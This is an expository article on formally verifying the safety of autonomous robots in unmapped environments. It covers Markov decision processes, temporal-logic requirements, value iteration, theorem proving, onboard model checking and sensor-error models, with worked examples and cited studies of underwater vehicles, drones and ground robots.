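# Verifying the safety of autonomous robots in unknown environments: underwater vehicles, drones, mine exploration and robots near people

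## Robots, unknown places and what verification means

An autonomous robot is a machine that decides for itself how to carry out a physical task. Engineers now send these robots under ice shelves, over suburban streets, into mines and reactor buildings, and through offices and care homes. Nobody has a full description of these places before the robot arrives, and a poor decision can wreck the robot or hurt a bystander.

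Formal verification is one way to gain confidence in a robot before deploying it. Engineers build a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, state the safety requirement precisely, and then determine, by proof or exhaustive computation, whether the model meets it. When the model includes chance events such as gusts or wheel slip, the result is usually a probability, computed by probabilistic model checking. Even if the calculation is correct, the robot may behave differently in the field than it does in the model. The larger this difference, known as the model-to-field gap, the less useful a proof is to the person launching the robot.

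### What can go wrong

Underwater vehicles often work where nobody can reach them. The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran spent more than 24 hours at a time below Antarctic ice without communication. In January 2024 its team took it back to the Dotson Ice Shelf. On the last planned dive of the expedition it did not appear at the programmed rendezvous point, and a search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing, according to the University of Gothenburg's *underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. One of the researchers said that experience from more than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence, but that "the challenging environment beat us" (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). The university has since brought in a successor, Ran II, according to Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026). In open water, a strong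 current can carry a vehicle into shallows it would not otherwise have entered.

Wind is uncertain, and a gust can push a drone off its planned path. Drones can also hit obstacles. In November 2026, an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a residential garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). The US Federal Aviation Administration and National Transportation Safety Board are investigating (Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

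A robot that explores a mine or a reactor building may have a good floor plan but no measurements of the radiation in each room. *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction* (Stephens, Budd and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as staying where the radiation or slope is within a set threshold. The robot has to approach a place to measure it, and by then it may be too late to turn round. The robot can also fail by getting stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several exploration rules for a simulated rover on 120 by 70 metres of cratered ground. Under a rule that ignored whether the rover could get back, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target and left most of the area unexplored.

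Robots near people work in surroundings that move. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To obey it, a robot must detect the person from raw sensor signals, decide to stop, and stop in time. An error in any step breaks the rule, and engineers describe each step in a different technical language, so showing that the detector and the brakes work does not yet show that the robot keeps its distance.

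### Testing and proof

The usual way to find such errors is to run the robot and watch. Testing is indispensable, but it covers only a sample of the robot's behaviour. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Ran's record illustrates this, since a vehicle with a 7% chance of loss on every dive would still return from forty dives in a row about one time in eighteen.

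Verification is even harder when accidents are rare. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a road vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. To show this with 95% confidence by driving alone, a fleet would need to drive for about three million hours without an accident, which is about 340 years for one vehicle running day and night. During that time, the public would share the road with vehicles not yet shown to be safe.

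Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones and can't injure anyone. Moss, Koren and colleagues describe methods that treat the robot's software as a black box, place it in a simulated environment and look for failures. They take this approach because the systems are often too complex for formal verification and real trials can be too dangerous during development. A simulator can run far more trials than a test site, but each run still follows only one course of events.

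Formal verification checks a model of the system and covers every course of events that the model allows, including those no tester would have thought to try. Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems engineers cannot verify the system itself, so they verify a simplified version that keeps the features relevant to the requirement. Such verification is "only as good as the model of the system", as a lecture in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* puts it. For example, a proof that a drone avoids every obstacle on its map does not cover a cable missing from the map. Leahy and colleagues call such omissions "unknown unknowns" and regard them as a central difficulty, since a designer cannot model a feature of the environment that nobody knows about.

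### States, actions and policies

In this field, a *state* is everything a model records about the situation at one moment. For an underwater vehicle, it might be a grid cell, a depth and a battery level. An *action* is something the robot can choose to do, such as moving north or surfacing.

A *Markov chain* is a model that moves between states according to probabilities, with no choices. For example, a patrol robot that always follows the same loop might move on from each corridor with probability 0.95, and find the way blocked and wait with probability 0.05. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, so the state must include anything that affects the future. If a low battery slows the robot, the state must include the battery level, which makes the model larger. With 1,000 locations and 50 battery levels, it has 50,000 states.

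A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds choice. It consists of a set of states S, an initial state, a set of actions A, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the robot can choose between east and southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays with probability 0.4.

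A *policy* is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each state, for example "go east in the first cell and south in the second". Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each event has a definite probability. A policy may also use memory or choose actions at random, but neither is necessary in an MDP when the only aim is to maximize the probability of reaching a target.

The most common requirement is that the robot reach a goal without entering any forbidden state on the way. This is a *reach-avoid requirement*, and the probability that the robot satisfies it is the reach-avoid probability. For example, if a crater is forbidden, a rover that drives through it fails the requirement even if it later reaches its sampling site.

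Engineers state requirements unambiguously in *temporal logic*, a formal language for the order and timing of events. Its basic operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next step") and U ("until"). The reach-avoid requirement becomes ¬hazard U goal, which means that the robot must avoid hazards until it reaches the goal, and must eventually reach it. In PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the query P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] checks whether the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. The query Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] computes the highest probability of meeting the reach-avoid requirement that any policy can achieve. Longer formulas can describe a whole mission, such as inspecting three sensors in any order while keeping out of one area.

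### Three kinds of uncertainty

All these probabilities have to come from somewhere, and "uncertainty" covers things that need different treatment.

*Process noise* is random disturbance in how the robot moves. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a car that repeatedly accelerates with the same force but never reaches exactly the same speed. Gusts and eddies have the same effect on drones and underwater vehicles. An MDP represents process noise in its transition probabilities.

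*Sensor noise* is random error in the robot's measurements. The robot may be in the right place while its position estimate is two metres off. A model with sensor noise needs a second set of probabilities, for what the robot observes in each state. This makes the model a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the robot acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in.

*Ignorance of the environment*, unlike noise, concerns quantities that are fixed but unknown. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. A better weighing would reveal the mass. The radiation in an unvisited room and the position of a cable are also fixed but unknown. More data reduces this ignorance but does not reduce noise. Researchers call noise of either sort *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance *epistemic* uncertainty.

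Randomness and ignorance often occur together. Wind gusts are random, and without wind records an engineer also doesn't know how much the wind varies. A thousand hours of records would show how often gusts of a given strength occur, but the gusts would still be random. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods tend to address one problem and neglect the other. Established methods of safe control assume that the engineer already knows how the robot moves, while methods for safe exploration often leave out randomness, such as when a rover skids on ground it has never seen or a household robot pushes unmapped objects around a pantry.

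An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) uses a single number for each transition probability, as if that number were certain. Several other models explicitly represent what is unknown. An interval MDP gives each transition probability as a range, and a Gaussian process predicts a quantity at unvisited places along with a margin of error. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and scores each policy by how risky its results are across the possible values of those probabilities.

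### Two routes to the same goal

For example, a robot has to get from a fork in a tunnel to a charging station. The short route crosses 5 cells, and the robot has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck in each. The long route crosses 12 cells with smoother ground, where the engineer estimates the chance at 0.2% per cell. If the failures are independent, the chance of arriving by either route is the chance of getting through one of its cells, raised to the power of the number of cells.

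| Route | Cells | Failure chance per cell | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 1% | 0.99⁵ = 0.951 |
| Long, as modelled | 12 | 0.2% | 0.998¹² = 0.976 |
| Long, if the true rate is 1% | 12 | 1% | 0.99¹² = 0.886 |

On the engineer's figures, the long route halves the risk of losing the robot. Now suppose that the smooth-looking ground is loose and its true failure rate is also 1%. The chance of arriving by the long route drops to 0.886, and a robot that follows the "optimal" policy runs more than twice the risk of one that ignores it. The arithmetic was correct, and a second model checker would have produced the same result from the same figures.

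The choice can be wrong even if the true rate is below 1%. The routes are equally safe when the long route's failure rate is about 0.42% per cell, so an error of roughly a factor of two is enough. Errors of that size are easy to make with rare events. An estimate of 0.2% might rest on one failure in 500 crossings, but if the true rate were 0.42%, 500 crossings would still produce one failure or none about 38% of the time. Badings and colleagues note that single estimated probabilities carry statistical error and that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in them.

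### Value iteration

With two routes, a person can find the best policy by comparing two products, but finding it in a building with thousands of states, several actions in each and many loops requires an algorithm. Probabilistic model checkers most often use value iteration, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. For each state s, value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of the best chance of reaching the goal safely from there.

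1. Give the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0. The forbidden states keep their 0 throughout.
2. For each remaining state and each action available in it, multiply the probability of every outcome by the value of the state it leads to, and add up the results. The largest sum becomes the state's new value: V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).
3. Repeat the sweep over all states until the values have settled.
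4. Read off the policy, which in each state takes the action with the largest sum.

In the tunnel, the first sweep gives the last cell of the short route the value 0.99 and the last cell of the long route 0.998. Each further sweep extends the calculation one cell back along both routes. After five sweeps it reaches the fork along the short route, and the fork's value becomes 0.951. That value stays the same for six more sweeps because the calculation along the long route has not yet reached the fork. On the twelfth sweep it does, the fork's value rises to 0.976, and the preferred action switches to the long route. Checking only the fork and stopping when its value held steady would have sent the robot the wrong way.

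In models with loops, the values approach the answer without reaching it. If a robot moves on with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put and tries again, its chance of eventually moving on is 1, but successive sweeps give 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and so on. A small change between two sweeps does not prove that the remaining error is small, so researchers have developed variants with a guaranteed accuracy. When the requirement has a deadline, such as "within ten steps", a fixed number of sweeps gives the answer.

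### Checking a design and synthesising a policy

Engineers can use the same model to answer more than one kind of question. Suppose the robot must reach the charging station with probability at least 0.96, and the engineer has already programmed it to take the short route. The design is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain. The computed probability is 0.951, so the design fails the requirement.

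A stricter check is whether every policy meets the requirement. It is suitable when the engineer does not control the choices, for instance because a human operator will pick the route on the day. The value for the worst policy is again 0.951, so this check fails too.

In *synthesis* the engineer leaves the choice open and has the tool find a policy that meets the requirement. Here it returns the long route, with a guaranteed probability of 0.976. Because one calculation produces both the policy and its guarantee, the literature calls such policies "correct by construction", but both are only as accurate as the model. With the true rate of 1% on the long route, the best achievable probability is 0.951 and no policy meets the requirement. Synthesis is arguably more exposed to such errors than checking, because an optimiser picks whichever option looks best in the model, and an option can look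 best because someone has underestimated its risk.

### From randomised algorithms to robots

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove that algorithms that toss coins were correct. Researchers then applied it to communication networks. One analysis of the Bluetooth protocol involved models with more than ten billion states, which was feasible because the models had a regular structure that software could store compactly. Later users applied the technique to airbags, pacemakers, satellites and the chemistry of cells. PRISM and a second general tool, Storm, made it available to people who had not written the model-checking algorithms. The 2025 survey sorts about 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography.

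Early work on robots mostly analysed designs on paper. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) collects case studies that include a PRISM model of a swarm of foraging robots. The emphasis has since moved towards synthesis, and some of the results have been used outside the laboratory. In one long-running project, mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly ran model checking inside their control software as their maps changed. In another, a planner for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks produced policies that outperformed existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. The exploration framework of Stephens and colleagues also uses PRISM as its solver.

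Probabilistic methods are still in the minority. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to autonomous robots. Model checking of any kind appeared in 130 of them, but only 21 used a probabilistic temporal logic to state requirements, compared with 90 that used temporal logic without probabilities. Runtime verification, which monitors the robot during operation, appeared in 24 papers, theorem proving in 18, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15. Azaiez and colleagues warn that their search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the counts for all three.

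## Writing the safety requirement and choosing a proof method

All of these methods need a precise requirement to check. Operators usually start from plain demands, such as "do not hit the seabed" and "turn back with enough battery". For an underwater survey vehicle, an engineer can combine such demands into one reach-avoid requirement:

¬(hit ∨ flat) U home

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a collision and a flat battery both count as hazards. Somebody still has to define "hit", "flat" and "home", and a proof is only as reliable as those definitions.

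### How a requirement can go wrong

One mistake is to leave out the goal. The shorter formula G ¬(hit ∨ flat) covers only safety, so a vehicle that never leaves the dock satisfies it. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) makes the same point about a motionless robot and therefore pairs safety with *liveness*, the property that the robot can reach its goal.

Planners that maximise a score can have the same problem. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning framework for underwater vehicles in which each survey point earns a reward and costs energy. If the reward is smaller than the cost, the best-scoring plan is to visit no points. The engineer has to set the reward for each point above its energy cost, and the reward for reaching the recovery position far above the survey rewards combined.

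A robot can also stop before finishing its mission. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a radiation-inspection robot with separate end states for completing the mission, entering a forbidden zone, and ending early through a battery abort or emergency retrieval. Every aborted mission satisfies the requirement "never enter the forbidden zone", so an engineer who wants the inspection done also has to check the probability of completion.

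A missing time limit in a requirement is hard to spot. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (Zhao, Osborne and colleagues, 2019) models a drone that inspects a wind farm and flies back to recharge whenever its battery runs low. Its formula for success was F success, which means that the mission eventually succeeds, with no deadline. The probability of success was 1 both in fairly steady wind, where the mission took 78 hours on average, and in more changeable wind, where it took 125. A maintenance team with a four-day window would need the bounded form, F≤t success. These probabilities also account only for flat batteries, because the model gave every other failure a probability of zero.

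A rule can also be wrong because it compares quantities in different units. In the GRAVITAS code as printed, the vehicle may set off for a position only if its energy level is at least the distance to that position. The next lines subtract the distance multiplied by the energy used per metre. If the vehicle has 100 units of energy left, the position is 80 metres away and each metre uses 2 units, the vehicle meets the condition even though the trip needs 160 units. A separate check that the energy level never drops below zero would expose the error, which is a good reason to state the requirement independently of the rule meant to enforce it.

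Requirements that are reasonable individually can be impossible to satisfy together. In an example from Bride and colleagues, a vehicle must surface to report by satellite but also avoid a hostile ship nearby. Their model checker found no sequence of actions that achieved both until they added an action for moving away from the ship first.

### What counts as a collision

Even "do not hit anything" can mean several things. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four versions of this requirement and proves each for a class of wheeled robots.

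| Version | What the robot must do | What the engineer assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | Never touch an obstacle while driving | They stay below a known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | Also stop only where a moving obstacle has room to avoid it | Known top speed, braking power and reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | Never touch an obstacle while driving, unless it came from outside the sensors' view and the robot had stayed within the area it could see | Known top speed |

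Passive safety allows a robot to stop in the path of a fast vehicle, because it requires only that the robot be stationary when a collision happens. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but an engineer must know how well other vehicles brake to apply it.

Static safety is the simplest case, and it still needs a bound on how quickly the robot reacts. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

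v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is its speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest possible delay between control decisions. The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second allows for the robot speeding up throughout the delay and then having to brake from a higher speed. At 1 metre per second, with A and b both 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the terms come to 0.50 and 0.44 metres. The delay almost doubles the distance needed. Without an upper limit on ε, no distance would be safe, since the controller might never run again.

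### Languages and methods

Once the requirement is settled, the engineer has to choose how to check it. In their survey, Luckcuck and colleagues divide the difficulties into external ones, which come from the robot's surroundings, and internal ones, which come from how the robot is organised. They also separate *formalisms*, the languages for describing a robot and its requirements, from *approaches*, the ways of checking them. One formalism can be used with several approaches. For example, their table lists linear temporal logic, which uses the operators F, G, X and U, with both a model checker for certifying pilotless aircraft and a toolkit that plans missions for a firefighting robot. Choosing temporal logic for the survey vehicle's requirement therefore does not determine how to check it.

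### Theorem proving for a marine vehicle

In theorem proving, an engineer writes the model and the requirement as mathematical statements and constructs a proof, which a program checks step by step. One proof can cover infinitely many positions and speeds, so the method suits a *hybrid system*, in which a controller switches between modes while the vehicle moves continuously.

Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, applied it to the C-Worker 5, a boat for surveying the seabed. Its safety controller has four modes. In operator control, a person steers. In the main operating mode, the boat heads for its next waypoint at full speed. In high caution, it slows down because an obstacle is near, and in collision avoidance it takes evasive action. Foster and colleagues first simulated the boat in Octave, a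 program for numerical computation. In the one run they show, the boat turned aside and slowed when the obstacle came within its braking distance of about 13 metres. They then translated the model into Isabelle, a proof assistant, to cover situations they had not simulated.

The Isabelle model is a loop in which the safety controller picks a mode and a target speed, the autopilot turns these into a force, and the boat moves according to its equations of motion for a short time. The main proof technique, *differential induction*, avoids solving those equations. For example, showing that one quantity starts below another and never grows faster proves that it always stays below.

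Foster and colleagues used this to prove that a boat accelerating along its direction of travel keeps a constant heading. They also proved that if the boat is in the main mode and heading for its waypoint, and an obstacle is within a set distance, the controller switches to high caution and lowers the target speed. They did not prove that the boat slows down in time or that it never hits anything. Their model leaves out crosswind, water resistance and moving obstacles, and they had not yet specified what the boat does in collision avoidance mode.

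The theorem about the mode switch also shows that a property can be proved correctly and still not be what was intended. In the written description, high caution is for obstacles that are near the boat but off its path, and a boat on course to hit something should go into collision avoidance. The theorem has no exception for an obstacle dead ahead. It still holds for the simplified controller printed in the paper, because that controller checks for a collision course first and a nearby obstacle second, and the second result overwrites the first.

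Theorem proving can show that the survey vehicle won't hit anything at any instant, including between control decisions. Mitsch and colleagues proved freedom from collision under the assumptions in the table above. Neither their proof nor the one by Foster and colleagues covers the battery. The main drawback of theorem proving is the skilled labour it requires. Foster and colleagues say the challenge is finding the right invariants, which are properties that hold throughout the motion, and they had to prove some of the supporting arithmetic by hand. However, a proof can still apply after the robot changes. Mitsch and colleagues kept braking power, acceleration and delay as symbols, so a robot with better brakes needs new numbers in the formula but no new proof.

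### Exhaustive model checking of plans

A model checker explores every sequence of decisions that a finite model allows. Model checking also suits the decision rules of a care robot. GRAVITAS uses a model checker called PAT to plan as well as to verify. The model records the vehicle's position, its remaining energy and which survey points it has visited. The engineer asks PAT to check whether the vehicle can visit all the critical points and to find the way of doing so with the highest reward. PAT returns a sequence of actions, which serves as the plan.

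Bride and colleagues then checked the planning model itself and showed that it never produces a plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile ship. For the survey vehicle, this result covers both "hit" and "flat", and the plan ends at home.

But in the planning model the vehicle jumps from one listed position to the next. The obstacle check compares the vehicle's coordinates with those of each obstacle, so it would miss a rock halfway between two positions. A separate program turns the plan into a smooth path that the vehicle can follow, and Bride and colleagues do not verify that step.

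The battery result depends on the energy figures in the model. Bride and colleagues tested GRAVITAS only in simulation, on a mission with three survey areas and random strong currents that doubled energy use. In the run they report, the first area took 23,284 units of energy instead of the expected 14,400. The software raised its estimates of future consumption to 162% of the original, calculated that the battery could not cover both remaining areas, and dropped one. The vehicle reached its recovery point. The original plan had passed the battery check with estimates that were too low, so the mission needed replanning to succeed. The software could not have saved energy this way on the last leg home, when no surveys remained.

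### State explosion

Exhaustive checking is automatic, but the number of states can grow very quickly, a problem called *state explosion*. Each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the total. Suppose the robot in the earlier example, whose locations and battery levels gave 50,000 states, also has five sites to inspect. The model must record whether the robot has finished each one, which multiplies the total by 2⁵ and gives 1.6 million states. With ten sites there are 51 million, and with twenty there are 52 billion.

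Bride and colleagues measured its effect using the kind of small computer fitted to their vehicle. They timed a simple model, which chose only the order of the survey areas, and a detailed one, which also chose where to enter and leave each area.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

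At its cruising speed of 5.4 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 440 metres while waiting for the slowest of these answers. Bride and colleagues suggest letting a faster, unverified planner propose a plan and using PAT to check only that plan, because following one path through the model is much quicker than exploring them all. A plan that passes has the same guarantee, although it may not be the best available.

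Models checked before launch can be far larger. The model in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), of a drone searching for objects, has 116,191,709 states. PRISM took about eight minutes to build it and five to fourteen minutes to check each property.

### Model checking while the robot moves

Some robots have no map to check in advance, so the check has to run on the robot once its sensors detect an obstacle. An early attempt connected SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, to a simulated car. Checking the model took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it first took about 3 seconds (Chandler, Miller and colleagues, 2023, *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*).

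Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, avoided the delay by building a very small model checker into the control software of a wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot normally drives straight ahead. When its laser scanner detects an obstacle, the software builds a model of the immediate surroundings with 15 states, linked by driving straight and by 90-degree turns left or right. It then checks the claim that *no* sequence of moves stays safe until the way ahead is clear. If the claim is false, the counterexample is a safe sequence, and the robot carries it out.

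Planning took 10.1 milliseconds on average in one experiment and at most 21.62 milliseconds across both, against a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The checker needed at most 372 bytes of memory. In 45 runs out of a dead end, the model-checking robot had no collisions, compared with three in 45 runs for a controller that planned only one move ahead. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four, so the counts are weak evidence that the robot collides less. The evidence that it is more efficient is stronger, because its routes out were significantly shorter. In two five-minute comparisons in a larger enclosure, the simpler controller got stuck in the dead end for 89 and 79 seconds, while the model-checking robot never got stuck there.

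These results come from real machines, but the guarantee assumes that nothing else moves, the sensor error is bounded and the robot turns roughly as commanded. Chandler and colleagues give an informal proof that no obstacle can enter a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof requires the robot to watch a strip ahead as wide as that zone. They narrowed the strip on the real robot to let the robot fit through tight passages, so an obstacle could enter the zone unnoticed and the robot's tail could hit it during a turn. On a second robot, the scanner reported points where there was no object, and the robot steered around such points in one of nine runs.

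For the survey vehicle, this method addresses "hit" for the next few moves, using obstacles that nobody had mapped. It doesn't address "flat" or "home". The robot has no destination, and Chandler and colleagues note that it could still end up going back and forth between parallel walls.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance that a robot will meet a requirement, such as getting home, while the other three methods give a yes-or-no answer. If a gust or current can always be a little stronger than expected, that answer may be no, however good the design.

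The wind-farm drone of Zhao and colleagues has to inspect 36 turbines. Before each take-off, flight to a turbine or inspection, it predicts how much charge it will have after the next inspection, and returns to base if the figure is below a set reserve. The wind is either low or high and may change before each action. With an 11 amp-hour battery, the model has roughly 110,000 states, and PRISM gives these results:

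| Reserve | Chance of wind changing before each action | Probability of success | Average mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 78 hours |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 65 hours |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 125 hours |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 94 hours |

An operator can see the downside of the smaller reserve, which a yes-or-no check would not show. However, part of the apparent time saving comes from including missions that ended early because the battery ran out.

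The model also exposed a flaw in the rule. With a 30% reserve, a slightly larger battery of 12 to 13 amp-hours made the drone less likely to succeed. In one failed mission, the battery had lost some of its capacity after 22 recharges. The drone finished an inspection in high wind with 3.7 amp-hours left, just above its reserve. It used 3.2 of them flying back, and the remaining 0.5 was not enough to land. The rule required a fixed percentage of charge after the inspection, regardless of how much the drone needed to get home from that turbine in that wind. Simpler battery models missed this failure because they ignored ageing and the faster drain at low charge.

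*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) took some of its figures from small simulations, including a 0.00018 chance per second that the drone's actuator fails. Even this small rate adds up to about 10% over ten minutes. Simplifying the model also makes its results less precise. The drone model with 116 million states rounded the duration of each action both up and down to whole numbers, so it gives the probability of a successful mission only as a range, from 0.679 to 0.761.

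### Choosing a method

The choice of proof method depends first on where the failure would occur. If the danger is that the vehicle cannot stop in time, the model must include continuous motion and reaction delays, which favours theorem proving. If the danger lies in the order of decisions, such as surveying one more area before turning back, exhaustive model checking fits better and needs less manual work. If the vehicle discovers obstacles only during the mission, it must do some of the checking on board, using a model small enough to check within the control deadline.

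The choice depends just as much on the available data. A probability of 0.91 is not very useful if someone guessed how often the wind changes instead of measuring it. An engineer without such measurements may find it easier to defend a limit, such as a maximum current speed, and prove that the vehicle is safe below it. When good records exist and no design can rule out the hazard, a probability is more informative than a failed proof.

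How often the design will change also matters when choosing a proof method. A proof with symbolic parameters still holds after a change of brakes or sensors, but a new control mode requires more work from a specialist. Engineers can rerun a model checker overnight after any change, as long as the model still fits in memory.

Few missions fit a single method, so engineers often need to split the requirement. For the survey vehicle, a model checker could verify the plan and its energy budget, assuming the vehicle stays close to the line between waypoints. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* proves that a ground robot stays within a set tolerance of its path and obeys its speed limits. An equivalent proof for the underwater vehicle, together with a check that each leg is clear of obstacles by at least that tolerance, would cover the movement between positions that GRAVITAS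 leaves unverified. Assumptions that neither proof can establish, such as the strength of the current, need to be monitored during the mission.

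## Putting sensor and position error into the model

Most of the proofs and checks described so far assume that the robot has accurate information about its position and surroundings. A controller that brakes within a set distance of an obstacle has to measure that distance, and a survey vehicle can follow a safe plan only if it knows where it is. Measurements from cameras, radiation detectors and the acoustic signals that fix an underwater vehicle's position all have some error. Engineers can ignore the error, widen the safety margins, put error probabilities into the model's transitions, or have the robot plan using a probability distribution over its possible states. Each option requires more data or computing than the one before.

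### Ignoring the error or widening the margins

Ignoring sensor and position error means treating each reading as exact. This is defensible when the error is small compared with the clearance the robot already keeps. It fails when neighbouring cells require different actions, because a robot that mistakes which cell it is in takes the action meant for another cell.

The simplest correction is to widen the safety margin. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needed 0.94 metres of clearance under the braking formula of Mitsch and colleagues. If its sensor can overstate a distance by up to 0.3 metres, the robot should require a reading of at least 1.24 metres. The proof still holds because the true distance is at least 0.94 metres. However, a robot with wide margins can't use narrow passages. Chandler and colleagues narrowed the strip their robot watched for this reason, and lost part of their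 guarantee.

The margin also depends on the error having a limit. Suppose the distance error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. It will exceed 0.3 metres in the dangerous direction about once in 740 readings, or about 49 times an hour at ten readings a second.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic version of this approach called a *perception contract*. The engineer calculates how accurate perception must be for the proof of the whole system to work, then has to show that perception is that accurate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts cannot quantify safety when perception fails to meet them. A margin also doesn't help when the detector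 misses an obstacle entirely, because there is no measured distance to correct.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) presents a method that searches for simulated runs that break the safety requirement, uses them to build a simple model of the perception error, and synthesises a controller that tolerates such errors. It repeats these steps until the controller stays safe. The paper demonstrates the method on lane keeping and automatic braking, both in simulation.

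### Error probabilities in the transitions

Suppose an obstacle stands in a doorway 10% of the time. The robot's detector misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty doorways. The robot drives through on a "clear" reading and waits on an alarm.

A model that ignores the error gives a collision probability of zero. With the error rates included, the robot hits something in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of doorways. Over a route with 20 doorways, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The robot also waits for no reason at 1.8% of doorways.

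The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of P(y | s) over every sensor reading y that makes the controller move the robot from s to s′. For a fixed controller, these probabilities define an ordinary Markov chain, which PRISM or Storm can check.

Synthesis needs more care because value iteration chooses the best action for each true state, as if the robot could see it. In the doorway example it would return the policy "wait when there is an obstacle", which no robot with this detector can follow. The tool has to search only among controllers that act on the detector's reading.

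### Planning over beliefs

A controller that acts only on the latest reading throws away what the robot learned earlier. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) lets the policy use the whole history, which the robot summarises in its belief b. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the probability b(s) of each state s:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

The sum gives the predicted probability that the action has taken the robot to state s′. The factor P(o | s′) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

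In the doorway example, a stationary obstacle makes the prediction step trivial. After one "clear" reading:

| State | Belief before | Chance of "clear" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.56% |
| No obstacle | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 | 99.44% |

An alarm would have raised the chance of an obstacle to 84%. If a second reading is also "clear" and its error is independent of the first, the chance of an obstacle drops to 0.03%. A robot that may proceed only when the risk is below 0.1% should therefore take a second reading, and a POMDP planner can make this choice by weighing the delay against the information gained.

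Some missions are possible only if the robot's policy has memory. In a variation on their six-cell grid example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues make two of the cells look the same to the robot. If it always takes the same action in both, it has no chance of reaching its goal safely. A policy with memory can succeed by sending the robot east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the further cell, and then south.

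The drawback is the number of beliefs. A robot with 1,000 possible locations has 1,000 states in an MDP, but a POMDP planner needs an action for each of the infinitely many ways of spreading probability over those locations. Even if every probability had to be a multiple of 10%, there would be about 3 × 10²³ beliefs. Planning forward from a known start avoids most of them, but the number of possible histories of actions and readings grows exponentially. With four actions and two possible readings at each step, there are more than a billion histories after ten steps.

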